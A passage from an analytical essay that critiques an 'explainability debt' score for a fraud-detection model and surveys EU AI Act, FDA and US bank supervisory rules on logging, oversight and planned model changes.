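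*TRACE*, a governance framework by Harish Kant Pathak (unrelated to the deployment gate of the same name described earlier), begins with an audit of a fraud model that processed 50,000 transactions a day. The auditors asked why the model had denied a particular transaction. The company had SHAP and another attribution tool, LIME, but for many decisions it could not produce an explanation that met its required standard. Months of forensic work followed. Pathak calls the share of decisions with inadequate explanations "explainability debt".

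The score behind that share has three parts. Half the weight goes to how much of the prediction's variance the top eight SHAP features account for, 30% to how well SHAP and LIME agree on the ranking, and 20% to how stable the explanations of similar transactions are from week to week. A decision counts as debt if its score is below 0.75, a limit the company chose with its lawyers and compliance staff. None of the three parts measures whether an explanation is correct, and the stability part would lower the score of a model that had rightly changed after concept drift.

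Pathak reports that the debt rose from 11% of decisions at launch to 23% at the audit a year later, and that the failure was predictable six months ahead. The figures do not support the claim that it was predictable. Pathak reports a trend of 0.8 percentage points a week, which would have taken the debt above 50% by the audit, but the published values rise by only about 0.24 points a week. At that rate from week 26, the debt would pass the 25% limit at around week 60, not week 50 as Pathak projected. Pathak also calls the debt on audit day a breach, although it was still below the limit.

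Another headline result is that transactions above $10,000 made up 12% of the volume but accounted for 18 of the 23 percentage points of debt, even though a group with 12% of decisions can contribute at most 12 points. The weekly samples deliberately oversampled large transactions, which would raise the group's share to about 47%. But at the reported failure rate of 62%, the group would then contribute 29 points, more than the total. The audit is still a useful warning that having a SHAP tool does not guarantee a usable answer about a past decision, but the paper is weak evidence that the score predicts anything.

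### The EU's rules and their new dates

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems it classifies as high-risk. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices. As of December 2026, the Act's requirements on logging, human oversight and feedback loops are therefore law but do not yet apply.

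Pathak is therefore wrong that enforcement of Article 13 began on 2 August 2026. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output. It doesn't require a company to explain any decision on demand, although Pathak suggests it does. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but doesn't prescribe a method.

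These duties may not apply to a card-fraud detector, because the Annex III entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank that used the same model to decide who gets a loan could not rely on that exclusion. Many patient monitors that use AI will probably be high-risk because of the medical-device rules.

Article 12, as reproduced with the new dates on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and the list does not include attributions. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the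 result.

Article 14 comes closer to requiring SHAP attributions, but it does not require them. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article mentions taking available interpretation tools into account, and these could include SHAP. Because SHAP failed to improve people's accuracy in some experiments, a provider would need other evidence that its reviewers can recognise a bad output.

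Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The daily fraud cycle carries this risk because the model's alerts determine which payments investigators label. A log of attributions could show the model relying more and more on one feature over many updates. The bank would still need to check some payments that the model had not flagged, because the log could not show how much fraud the model was missing. The European Commission's *Recital 155* describes monitoring after release as key to handling the risks of systems that keep learning.

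The Act also allows for changes planned in advance. Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must show that it meets the requirements. This process is called conformity assessment, and the provider must repeat it after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial only if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

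A lender could therefore write a plan that describes how it retrains the model, which parts of the model may change and which tests each update must pass, then keep the gate's records as evidence that it followed the plan. The tests could include SHAP limits as well as limits on accuracy.

A separate exemption covers high-risk systems released before the new dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), they fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment leaves open whether a routine retrain is a significant design change. A lender that wants to rely on the exemption should keep dated records of its feature lists, model types and training recipes, which would show a design change more clearly than SHAP values would.

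### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

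The FDA's guidance for device software that uses AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts for such a plan: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a patient monitor, the plan might allow retraining on data from new hospitals if the retrained model still detects a required share of the deteriorating patients in a fixed test set. The manufacturer could not use the plan to add a new sensor unless the plan mentioned that change.

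The guidance does not require attributions, but a manufacturer could add a SHAP comparison to the testing protocol. For example, the manufacturer could use it to hold back any update that began to rely heavily on which hospital ward a patient was in. The ward might reflect how ill doctors already thought the patient was, in which case the monitor would add little to their judgement. The manufacturer would still have to show that the updated monitor performed well enough.

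Quadri compares KYA's approval process to these plans. They are only partly similar, because the FDA approves a range of changes before they are made, whereas a KYA operator normally approves each change as it arises. An attribution gate could combine both approaches, with limits agreed in advance and a person reviewing any update that exceeds them.

### Guidance for US banks

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

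The guidance covers statistical models and ordinary machine learning, including a typical fraud classifier. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis, as well as generative and agentic AI. SR-Fraud uses a language model to rate each transaction, so if a bank copied it, the guidance would not cover the system's central component. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose suitable controls for such tools.

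Banks generally validate a model before its first use. How often they repeat the validation depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. For a model that retrains every night, a bank could reasonably validate the whole retraining process in depth periodically and use an automatic gate for each update. People with enough independence and authority to force changes should be able to challenge the model, which is another reason the team that builds the candidates should not control the gate's rules.

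SR 26-2 does not require SHAP values, but a bank could use a SHAP record to help assess whether a model's design is sound. For that assessment, the guidance says "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than a theoretical analysis. Logging the reviewer's decisions would fit its advice to document recommendations, responses and exceptions. The guidance treats comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes as a separate part of validation, and the bank would still need its fraud labels for that.

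The rules for newer systems remain unsettled. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three supervisors, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On 9 July 2026, the consultancy CRA still described that request as planned.
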